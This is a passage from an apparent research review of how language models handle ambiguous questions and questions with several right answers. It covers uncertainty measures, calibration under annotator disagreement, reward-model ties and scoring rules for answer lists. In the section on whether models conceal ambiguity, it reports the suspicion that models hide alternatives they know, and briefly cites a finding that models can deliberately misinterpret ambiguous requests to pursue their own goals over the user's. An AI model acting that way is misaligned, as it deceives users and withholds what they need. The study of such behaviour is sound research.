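|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 uncertainty measures did worse on average in both of the harder settings. Their scores were too high when several answers were right, because the models divided their probability among those answers, and too low when the question was ambiguous. On ambiguous questions, the models usually picked one reading and answered with less measured uncertainty than on questions they got wrong.

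Most of the drop in the ratio when questions have several right answers comes from the two largest models. With the probability of the answer as the measure of confidence, the published figures imply that the ratio fell only from 0.57 to 0.53 for the three smaller models, but from 0.60 to 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The ratios for these two are less certain because both models made few mistakes.

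*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* also found that confidence fell more in larger models as the number of right answers increased. Its 12,000 questions have one, two, four or six right answers. From one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its confidence, measured by how often repeated answers agreed, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The 8B version's confidence fell only 5.6 points, probably because it knew fewer of the right answers and so had fewer to alternate between. In one example, a model is asked 20 times to name a headache drug. It correctly answers acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, and is wrong twice. Its confidence in acetaminophen is then 0.3, although 90% of its answers are right.

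The paper's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers. With this method, the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 75.3% to 76.7% on a mixture of all the questions. The improvement is small, and when only one answer can be true, the sum overstates how likely any single answer is to be right. For the patient with abdominal pain, the probabilities of the three most likely diagnoses add up to 0.96, but a physician who acts on the first, at 0.55, will be wrong almost half the time.

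### A test against known answer distributions

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) estimated how often each right answer should appear, based on how often English Wikipedia states it. They then measured how far models were from those shares. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives shares of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. They did this for 3,021 questions from the existing collections MAQA and AmbigQA. A model's error on a question is the KL divergence of its answers from these shares. A good uncertainty measure should be higher for questions with larger errors.

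On TriviaQA, where each question was treated as having one right answer, seven measures ranked pairs of questions correctly 65% to 91% of the time across six models. On the new datasets, the measures did so only 49% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly better on AmbigQA, where different answers usually belong to different readings of the question. *MAQA* (2024) had reported that the performance of standard measures dropped more on questions with several answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous ones.

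When only one answer is right, the error is −ln of the probability the model gave it. A model that spreads its probability widely must have a large error, so high entropy reliably indicates one. When several answers can be right, entropy is no longer reliable, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no other score computed from the model's probabilities is either. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the true shares are also 0.6 and 0.4, its error is 0. If only the second answer is right, its error is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is the same too. The argument works for any number of options, K, because at least one of them has a probability of 1/K or less and could be the only right answer.

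The proof doesn't rule out getting the missing information from elsewhere, such as the model's internal activations. Tomov and colleagues trained small networks to predict the error from those activations, but the networks ranked only 56% to 65% of pairs correctly on the new datasets.

Whether these errors matter depends on what the user wants. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, the Wikipedia counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right by this answer list, but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives Anna a probability of 0. The test measures how well a model reproduces Wikipedia's frequencies, which matters little to someone who wants one name. But the proof doesn't depend on Wikipedia, and Goloburda and colleagues found similar failures when they scored answers as right or wrong.

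### Detecting ambiguity first

If the same uncertainty score means different things for clear and ambiguous questions, a developer could first estimate which kind of question the user has asked. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tried this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, with six uncertainty measures, five models and three datasets. They trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. If a separate classifier gives a question a 0.7 probability of being ambiguous, the system adds 0.7 times the first network's prediction to 0.3 times the second's.

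For answers from Qwen3 14B, this raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA when the only measure was semantic entropy, which is the entropy after merging answers that mean the same thing. With all six measures combined, the ratio rose much less, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA.

It isn't clear that the gains come from knowing which questions are ambiguous. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the classifier's estimates with the dataset's own labels, the ratio for semantic entropy on AmbigQA rose only to 0.471. On TriviaQA, the estimates raised the ratio for another measure from 0.204 to 0.568, while with the labels it was 0.196. The researchers suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But the classifier uses several features of the model's answers, so it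 may also be detecting questions that are hard for other reasons. Mistakes in the TriviaQA labels, which came from a language model, may explain part of the difference.

The classifier is weak. The chance that it rated an ambiguous question above a clear one was 69% to 73% on AmbigQA and 61% to 65% on the other datasets. It gave "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" a 0.53 probability of being ambiguous and "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" 0.44. The Pac-Man question has two accepted answers: 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty levels off. For this question, a predictor based on semantic entropy alone put the chance of an error at 73.8%, and adding the ambiguity estimate reduced this to 0.0%. But either number counts as correct, so a user who wanted the other one would still get the wrong answer without warning.

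Nahum and colleagues look for ambiguity in the question instead of the answers. They have a language model list possible clarifications, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. This avoids two problems with comparing answers. A model that lacks knowledge may give the same guess under every reading, which hides the ambiguity. A model's answers may also change with the wording even when the meaning doesn't. Their method rated an ambiguous question above a clear one 63.3% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for the best method based on answers. It also required the model to generate far less text.

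The rainbow question has one reading and many answers, so this method should give it a score near 0. A developer could treat a high score as a sign that a question is ambiguous. A low score with varied answers could still mean either that the model is in doubt or that several answers are right. To tell which, the developer could ask the model whether each answer is correct. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence*, Llama 3.1 70B's average confidence on one version of this check fell only from 79.2% to 75.4% as the number of right answers rose from one to six. But the model was badly overconfident, because its accuracy was between 48.0% and 61.7%.

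### Calibrated against what?

Calibration compares confidence with how often a model is right, so the developer has to decide what counts as right. Take 1,000 comments like the curt one, each with a split of 60% for "toxic" and 40% for "not toxic", and suppose that both labels are defensible. The table shows how often each answer would be right:

| Answer | Matches the majority label | Matches a randomly chosen rater | Belongs to the valid set |
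|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Not toxic | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Suppose 60% of annotators label each item "toxic" and the rest label it "not toxic". A model that answers "toxic" with a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated against the annotator distribution, but its confidence is 40 points too low against the majority label. Raising its confidence to 1 makes it calibrated against the majority label but 40 points too confident against the annotator distribution. A model that answers "not toxic" with a confidence of 1 is always wrong by the majority label, yet it is perfectly calibrated against the valid set, which contains both labels.

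Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, object to using the majority label for items on which people disagree. The usual score, expected calibration error, groups items by the model's confidence in its top answer and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. They imagine an ideal model that reports the exact share of votes each answer received. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower whenever people disagree. On about 1,500 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, this ideal model had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model, scored better, at 0.14. Changing the ideal model to lower its calibration error would make it match the votes less closely.

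Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before the softmax, cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and its probabilities matched the votes almost perfectly on fewer items than before.

Baan and colleagues recommend measuring that distance directly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the shares of the votes, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.3 away from a split of 0.6 and 0.4. It is not a proper scoring rule when items have few votes, although they call it one. With one vote per item, the distance is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so a model gets the best average by putting all its probability on the most popular option. With the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI,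 the problem is negligible.

Their argument is convincing for a model that should represent people's opinions. But a website that lets a panel vote on each comment might reasonably want the probability that the panel will choose "toxic". If 60% of all raters would choose it, that probability is 0.65 for a panel of three and about 0.98 for a panel of 101. A confidence of 0.6, 0.65 or 0.98 can therefore be right for the same comment, depending on the question the website wants answered.

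Calibration against the valid set suits the rainbow example, because a model should have full confidence that red is a correct answer. For the curt comment, somebody has to decide which labels are defensible. If both labels are, a confidence of 1 in either is correct, but the website can't use it to detect that people disagree.

### No credit for naming the other answers

Suppose a test gives 1 point when a model's main answer is one of the valid answers. "Red" scores 1, and so does "red, but blue is also correct", so the model gains nothing by mentioning blue.

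Some tests make it risky to give more than one answer. For questions with several right answers, Goloburda and colleagues marked a response as wrong if it contained any wrong answer. If a model is 99% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another, and the two are independent, naming both instead of only the first lowers its expected score from 0.99 to 0.79. For questions with one right answer, their grader rejected "X or Y" unless X and Y were both correct. A model that answers "appendicitis or kidney infection" would therefore score 0 even if the patient has appendicitis. This rule may be reasonable in a quiz, but it discourages models from giving a shortlist that a physician could use.

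Expected calibration error also doesn't measure how a model divides probability among the other answers. Suppose a website adds the label "spam", and two models both give "toxic" a probability of 0.6 for the curt comment. The first gives the remaining 0.4 to "not toxic" and the second gives it to "spam". They get the same calibration error, although only the first has identified the competing label. A cross-entropy score against the full set of votes would give the first model a better score. A penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain when it is unsure, but gives it no reason to mention a second answer when it is sure of the first.

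### Do models conceal ambiguity?

The lack of an incentive to disclose other answers does not show that models have learned those answers and omit them. A model that has learned only about the American version of *The Office*, for example, has no other answer to disclose. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a particular model can produce. Larger models tend to produce more of a question's correct answers.

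*Knowing but Not Showing* offers more direct evidence. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of 575 ambiguous questions when it was asked to answer them, but it called 75.5% of them ambiguous when it was asked to judge whether they were. However, it also called 51.8% of clear questions ambiguous, and 52.2% of questions rewritten to remove the ambiguity. Much of its apparent awareness may therefore be a tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so on 5.4% of clear questions and 4.9% of ambiguous ones, so its requests weren't a response to ambiguity.

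Goloburda and colleagues suggest that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity because training rewards direct answers. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't vary the reward, so they can't show that the reward is the cause. They also found that models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of ambiguous questions, but this is weak evidence of concealment because the prompt told the models to provide only the answer. Saparina and Lapata cite a more worrying finding, that language models can deliberately misinterpret ambiguous requests to advance their own goals over the user's. That would be strategic, whereas a model may leave out an alternative answer only because it doesn't know it or was told to be brief.

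### Putting the uncertainty into words

A language model can express its uncertainty in words instead of a number. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that chatbots should explain which answers are possible, why they can't choose between them, and what information would help. A reader can easily distinguish "Both colours are correct" from "I need a scan to tell these diseases apart". Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numbers are better when another program uses the output, since a program can easily apply a threshold to them.

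Models can write such sentences, but it is less clear whether they use them in the right cases. Nahum and colleagues asked three models directly whether questions were ambiguous. The chance that an ambiguous question got a higher ambiguity rating than a clear one was between 52% and 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67% on text questions, 58% on database requests and 52% on questions about images. Much stronger models released since then may do better.

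A model can also give a plausible list of alternatives that doesn't reflect its own uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that it might repeat a list it has seen in similar examples. They want measures that check whether the list includes every answer that is likely under the model and is otherwise as short as possible.

An experiment could test both the words and the suspicion of concealment. Researchers would give the model matched questions like those of Goloburda and colleagues, along with cases like the patient's in which the evidence is incomplete, and let it reply freely. They would count how often it correctly says that it is in doubt, that several answers are right, or that the question is ambiguous, and how often it wrongly says any of these about a clear question.

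For each ambiguous question, they would also ask the model about each reading in its own conversation. If the model can't answer the British version of the question about *The Office*, it may have left that version out because it doesn't know the answer. If it answers both versions correctly, and reliably tells ambiguous questions from clear ones when asked, but still gives only the American date in an ordinary reply, lack of knowledge is no longer a good explanation.

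To test whether the scoring causes the model to leave out valid alternatives, the researchers could train two copies of it, rewarding the first only for its main answer and the second also for naming valid alternatives. If the first copy mentioned alternatives less often than it did before training, but could still identify them when asked, the reward would have caused it to leave them out. If it rarely mentioned them even before training, the omissions must have another cause, such as the example responses it learned from earlier.

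## Whether one reward number can treat equally good answers equally

A reward model gives each response one number, so it treats "red" and "green" as equally good answers to the rainbow question only if both get the same number. This is possible in principle, but developers usually train reward models on forced choices between two responses, which can push the rewards of equally good answers apart. Even a small gap can have a large effect when developers use the rewards to train another model.

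### From a preference to a reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. If answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B has a reward of 2, the predicted share of people who prefer A is 73%, and it is the same for rewards of 103 and 102. If the rewards are equal, the predicted split is even.

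*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for one comparison as ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). When the two rewards are equal, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a rater who likes both colours has to pick one and picks red. A reward gap of 1 in favour of red lowers the loss to 0.31, and a gap of 3 lowers it to 0.05. The loss never reaches 0, so training on this comparison alone keeps pushing the two rewards apart.

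A vote for green narrows the gap between the two scores again. If a share v of many raters picks red, the average loss is lowest when the gap is ln(v/(1 − v)), which is 0 for an even split and 0.41 for a split of six to four. A reward model can therefore learn from forced choices that two answers are equal, but only if it is trained on enough votes on similar pairs and if people who accept both answers choose evenly between them. But habit can skew their choices. If 62% of them pick red just because it comes to mind first, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.5, even though all of them think green is just as good.

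### How a small gap becomes one answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce responses with high rewards, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a strength, β, times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give the known solution to this problem. The best model gives response y a probability of

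π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the formula for red by the formula for green cancels Z, so training multiplies the odds of red against green by exp(gap/β). With a strength of 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If all seven colours were equally likely at first and red is 0.5 ahead of the other six, the trained model answers "red" 96% of the time.

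Putting the two formulas together shows what happens to a split vote. The gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so training with a strength of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power:

| Raters who pick red over green | Reward gap | Factor on the odds | Red's share after training, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98% |
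| 70% | 0.85 | 4,784 | 99.98% |

With a strength of 1, the trained model would reproduce the raters' split. Malik and colleagues trained with a strength of 0.05, at which a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000. These figures apply to a fully optimised model. Real training often stops earlier, so the collapse may be less complete.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several candidate responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-N sampling, has no penalty to limit the effect of small reward differences. If "red" scores just 0.001 higher, it is selected whenever both colours are among the candidates.

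This is harmless for the rainbow question, but someone who dislikes a story idea and asks for another may get much the same idea again.

### Adding a tie

Raters could say that two responses are equally good if the form let them. In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to include this option. Their version has a parameter, θ, of at least 1, which sets how readily people declare a tie. The probability that A wins is

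exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B)))

and the probability that B wins has the same form with A and B exchanged. A tie takes the remaining probability. If the rewards are equal and θ is 2, A wins with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, B does too, and the chance of a tie is also 1/3. If A is ahead by 1, the probabilities are 0.58 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.27 for a tie. With θ = 1 ties are impossible, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again.

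A tie is most probable when the two rewards are equal, so training on a pair that a rater marked as tied pulls its rewards together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater would have had to pick a winner, and training on that choice would have pushed the rewards apart.

Liu and colleagues proposed this model for training on human preferences, and calculated that ignoring ties makes real differences look smaller. They assume that people who see no difference, but have to choose, do so at random, which splits the tie probability equally between the two responses. In the example with a true gap of 1, A gets 0.71 of the votes and B gets 0.29, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives a gap of only 0.90.

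Random choices between equally good answers split evenly, so they don't create a difference between those answers. The theorem would count against Bradley–Terry for the rainbow question only if raters favoured a particular colour, and Liu and colleagues assume they don't. Liu and colleagues also assume unlimited data, whereas a real reward model may be trained on only one vote for a pair of answers.

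Chance in training can also lead a reward model to score equally good answers differently. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Across ten reward models trained on the same collection of preferences, the gap between the two rewards averaged 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. At a penalty strength of 0.1, using a model with a gap of 0.22 would multiply the odds of one question over the other by 9.

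Liu and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiments is that people did not label the ties. Open language models marked ties in an existing dataset instead, and fine-tuning with the tie model then beat fine-tuning with Bradley–Terry. This shows that the method works on ties declared by a language model, but people may declare ties for other reasons, such as boredom.

Researchers now have data in which people marked responses as tied. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual annotations behind MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people compared each pair and could call it a tie. The paper's comparison of reward models didn't include the Rao–Kupper model, but its results show how ordinary reward models handle such pairs.

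### A test with 102 questions

Malik and colleagues built the Ties part of RewardBench 2 to check whether reward models treat equally correct answers alike. Each of its 102 questions, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has several correct answers and several wrong ones. The researchers wrote the questions with help from AI models and checked the answers by hand.

The score combines two tests. In the first, every correct answer must have a higher reward than every wrong one. In the second, the margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread between the highest and lowest correct ones. Malik and colleagues describe the result as a weighted score but don't give the weights in the first version of their paper. The table applies both tests to four imaginary reward models, taking the margin to be the lowest correct reward minus the highest wrong one:

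| Model | Red | Blue | Green | Brown | Margin | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.2 | fails both |
| B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | passes the first only |
| C | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | passes both |
| D | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | passes both |

Model D passes easily, yet its rewards for red and green differ by 0.5, enough to make red 148 times as likely as green after training with a strength of 0.1. Doubling all of its rewards would leave both results unchanged but raise that factor to about 22,000. A good Ties score therefore shows that a reward model's scores depend more on whether an answer is correct than on which correct answer it is, but not that a language model trained on those rewards will keep giving all the correct answers.

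The leading models that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025, all now old, scored between 60.6 and 88.3 on Ties. Training data made a large difference. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small language model, scored 62.4 when trained on one collection of preferences and 56.0 when trained on another. Training on both raised the score to 87.6, close to the best result from a model ten times the size.

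Repeated training on the same preferences had mixed effects. With a high learning rate, one reward model's Ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass through the data to 31.1 after three. Memorising arbitrary choices between equal answers could explain this drop, but the model's average over all six parts of the benchmark also fell, from 55.6 to 49.8. With a lower learning rate, the Ties score rose from 51.7 to 58.2.

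Instructions can help a judge that has had no such training. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that giving Qwen3-32B explicit criteria raised its result on Ties from 56.86% to 82.35%. Those percentages equal 58 and 84 of the 102 questions, so they are probably the unweighted share of questions passed and not comparable with the weighted scores. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) includes the rule behind the test in its judge's initial instructions, which tell it to keep the scores of correct answers close together and leave larger gaps between correct and wrong answers.

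Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 tested systems and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. But researchers who use the benchmark sometimes leave out its Ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes Ties because its judges have to choose one best response out of four. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) excludes it because it is scored differently, and counts any tie for first place on the remaining questions as an error. Counting ties as errors makes sense when only one response is right, but a judge tuned this way gets no credit for recognising that two responses are equally good. Malik and colleagues note that none of their tests of trained language models captures that skill either.

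### When people are divided

All the answers in Ties are correct, and nobody needs to prefer one, but in many real comparisons people disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Length was the most common cause, present in 38% of the disagreements they examined in one dataset and 44% in the other. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Other disagreements were about formatting, whether to refuse a request, or prompts that people had read in different ways.

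The researchers then compared three kinds of pair: those on which annotators agreed about the better response, those that most annotators called a tie, and those on which they were divided. One reward model had learned to predict the average helpfulness score, and the table gives its average gap between two responses. It also shows how often a language model acting as a judge named a winner when it could have declared a tie:

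| Kind of pair | Reward gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Divided | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often for divided pairs as for agreed preferences. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where the reward gap for divided pairs was midway between the gaps for agreed preferences and agreed ties, and the judge treated divided pairs slightly more like ties than like clear wins. Even for agreed ties, the judge named a winner about half the time.

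Bradley–Terry models did no better with ties. On the MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called ties, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 0.66. A pair with that probability has a reward gap of 0.66, which becomes a factor of about 760 at a penalty strength of 0.1. Training on every annotator's vote lowered the average probability to 0.58, which corresponds to a factor of 25. Random error alone would put the average above 0.5, because the calculation always uses the higher-scored response, but such error is no less harmful to a language model trained on these rewards.

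The judges also tend to favor other responses over some careful ones. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which a language model grades chatbots. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge favored compliance every time. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an underspecified request, and the judge favored a different response in five. A chatbot that asks for clarification, or refuses whenever some users would want it to, will therefore get a lower score for a policy that many people support.

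### A mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues address this by predicting two numbers for each response, the average reward and how much it varies from person to person. The model treats each person's reward for a response as a draw from a bell curve with that average and spread. If a person's rewards for two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts that the person will call the pair a tie. It predicts a slight preference if the difference is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant one if it is larger. Training fits the predicted proportions of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences to the annotators' answers.

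Suppose two responses have the same average reward. If the difference in their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, about 90% of people should call them tied, as they might with red and green. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should call them tied, and 45% should have a significant preference one way or the other, as they might with the two answers about the necklace. A single reward number would score the two responses equally in both cases.

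In practice the improvement was modest. Given one pair of responses that annotators disagreed about and one that they agreed about, ordinary reward models identified the disputed pair 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The mean-and-variance model did so 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the whole distribution of helpfulness scores reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance model predicted which response people preferred about as accurately as Bradley–Terry. But a developer who removed every pair it flagged as disputed would still discard many pairs with a clear preference and keep many disputed ones.

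### Ties that only mean the scale is coarse

Judges that rate one response at a time also produce many ties, but for a different reason. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 language models rate two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and equal or higher in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were tied. One smaller judge tied 69% of pairs. On a scale from 1 to 10, Llama's ties fell to 27%.

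Most of these ties arose because the judges rated nearly everything near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. The judges were also inconsistent, and even the most consistent one gave its most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

Girrbach and colleagues break the ties by averaging over the judge's probabilities for each rating. If the judge gives "red" a 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise a 4, "red" scores 4.4. If the probability of a 5 is 0.3 for "green", "green" scores 4.3. On pairs with a known better response, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary ratings or improved on it by up to five percentage points on average. However, they left true ties out of their tests. For the rainbow question, the coarse scale happened to rate the two colours equally, and averaging introduces an arbitrary gap of 0.1.

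Some systems also record a tie when a judge gives conflicting verdicts, as in *Open Rubric System* (2026), where the judge sees each pair of responses in both orders. Training a Rao–Kupper model on such ties would teach it that two responses are equally good when the judge had simply favoured whichever came first.

### Rewards with a whole distribution

Two reward models from 2026 predict more than a mean and a variance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* (2026) has the model assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. A wide distribution is meant to indicate uncertainty, and one with several peaks can represent disagreement between annotators. The probability that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case in which every response's distribution has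 the same single-peaked shape.

The training loss still penalises the model for rating two answers equally. Suppose the model is certain that red and green both deserve 5 out of 5. Neither can then get a strictly higher rating than the other, so the loss is infinite whichever colour the rater picked. Spreading the probability for each colour evenly over the five ratings raises the chance that the chosen one rates higher to 0.4 and lowers the loss to 0.92. A wide distribution can therefore result from a forced choice between two excellent answers rather than from doubt about them. Each comparison also pushes the chosen response towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom. The paper's additional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" should help, because red and green would both belong in the good range, though training would still separate them within it.

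Wang, He and colleagues (2026) drop the fixed scale in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model gradually refines random noise into a reward, guided by the prompt and response. Repeating this many times gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have any shape. A bell curve would misrepresent a response that half of people love and half hate, because it would peak in the middle, where nobody's opinion lies. They report that the samples have more distinct peaks as human disagreement grows.

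A developer can then use the spread to rank responses. One option, tested by Wang and colleagues, is to rank them by a cautious estimate below the average. Suppose everyone rates one response 3.5, while half rate another 5 and half rate it 3. The second has the higher average, 4, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 3. The first has no spread, so it stays at 3.5 and ranks higher. This method favors the people who dislike the second response over those who love it, and whether that is right depends on the use.

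Forced choices limit this method too. When the training data contain only preferences, Wang and colleagues set the target reward to 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. If half of the raters pick red over green, red's target is 0.5 in half of the comparisons and −0.5 in the other half. A model that fits those targets will predict a distribution of rewards for red with two peaks, just as it would if half of the raters disliked red. Their version trained on separate ratings of each response avoids this problem.

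### Equally good or divisive

One number is enough for answers that everybody accepts. If red and green have the same reward, training doesn't change their relative odds, so developers need to get the gap between their rewards close to 0. Letting raters declare ties would help. Developers could also round rewards, so that 3.2 and 2.9 both count as 3, but rounding erases small real differences and can still push close rewards apart, as when 2.6 becomes 3 and 2.4 becomes 2.

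Equal rewards are a poor solution for answers that divide people. If half of users want the long answer about necklaces and half want the short one, a language model that picks at random disappoints half of them. It would do better to learn which kind a user prefers, or to ask. But a single reward can't be used to determine when to do this, because the reward gap is 0 both when users don't mind which answer they get and when they care but are evenly split. If the split is 60 to 40, the minority's preference can almost disappear, as the table above shows.

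A second number solves this only if the labels distinguish raters who like both answers from raters who disagree about which is better. Forced choices don't, because either group can split evenly. Separate ratings do, because raters who like both answers give each a 5, while divided raters each give their preferred answer a 5 and the other a 2. Averaging the ratings of an evenly divided group before training would give both answers 3.5, the same as two mediocre answers.

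## Whether a model can be rewarded for several answers without being rewarded for hedging

A language model can give both "red" and "green" in one response. Developers who want such responses need a way to score whole lists. A second correct answer should raise the score, but a guess added only to improve the odds that something on the list is right should not.

### Lists with several right answers

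Suppose the valid answers are {A, B, C} and the model lists {A, B, D}. Precision, the share of listed answers that are valid, is 2/3. Recall, the share of valid answers that are listed, is also 2/3. F1 is twice the number of valid answers listed, divided by the combined length of the two lists, or 4/6 = 2/3. The Jaccard overlap is the number of answers in both lists divided by the number in at least one, or 2/4 = 1/2.

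Recall alone rewards hedging, because an extra answer can raise it but never lower it. Precision alone doesn't reward additional correct answers, since a model that answers the rainbow question with "red" already has perfect precision. F1 is a compromise between the two, under which "red" alone scores 2/8 = 0.25, all seven colours score 1, and all seven plus brown score 14/15 = 0.93.

Under F1, whether a doubtful answer is worth adding depends on the rest of the list. If h of the k listed answers are correct and there are n valid answers in all, adding one that is right with probability p changes the expected F1 from 2h/(k + n) to 2(h + p)/(k + n + 1). This raises the score only if p is greater than h/(k + n), which is half the current F1. For {A, B, D}, a fourth answer is worth adding if it has more than a 1/3 chance of being right. The threshold is lower for a worse list, so F1 encourages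 more guessing. If no listed answer is correct, adding any answer that might be right raises the expected F1.

### Lists with one true answer

For the patient with fever and abdominal pain, a longer list of diagnoses is more likely to include the disease but less useful to the physician. Discounted accuracy gives a list of m diagnoses a score of 1/m if it contains the true one and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the average probability of the listed diagnoses. This average can't exceed the probability of the most likely diagnosis, so adding a second diagnosis to the most likely one never raises the expected score.

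*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) compares two doctors to show the problem with giving half a point for a pair that contains the correct answer. One doctor picks at random between two diseases, and the other always names both. Both have an expected score of 1/2, even though only the second admits to being unsure. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) therefore proposed giving such a pair between 0.65 and 0.8 points. The version that gives 0.65 is called u65. Under u65, if only two diseases are possible, naming both always scores 0.65, while naming one scores, on average, the probability that it is correct. Naming both is therefore better when both probabilities are below 65%.

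For longer lists, u65 is 1.6x − 0.6x² and the more generous u80 is 2.2x − 1.2x², where x is the discounted accuracy. F1 also has a simple form when one answer is true. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) gives a general formula that reduces to 2/(1 + m) for a list of m answers that includes the true one. The table shows expected scores for the patient, with probabilities of 0.55 for appendicitis, 0.24 for kidney infection, 0.17 for an inflamed gallbladder and 0.04 for food poisoning:

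| Diagnoses listed | Chance of including the true one | Discounted accuracy | u65 | F1 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

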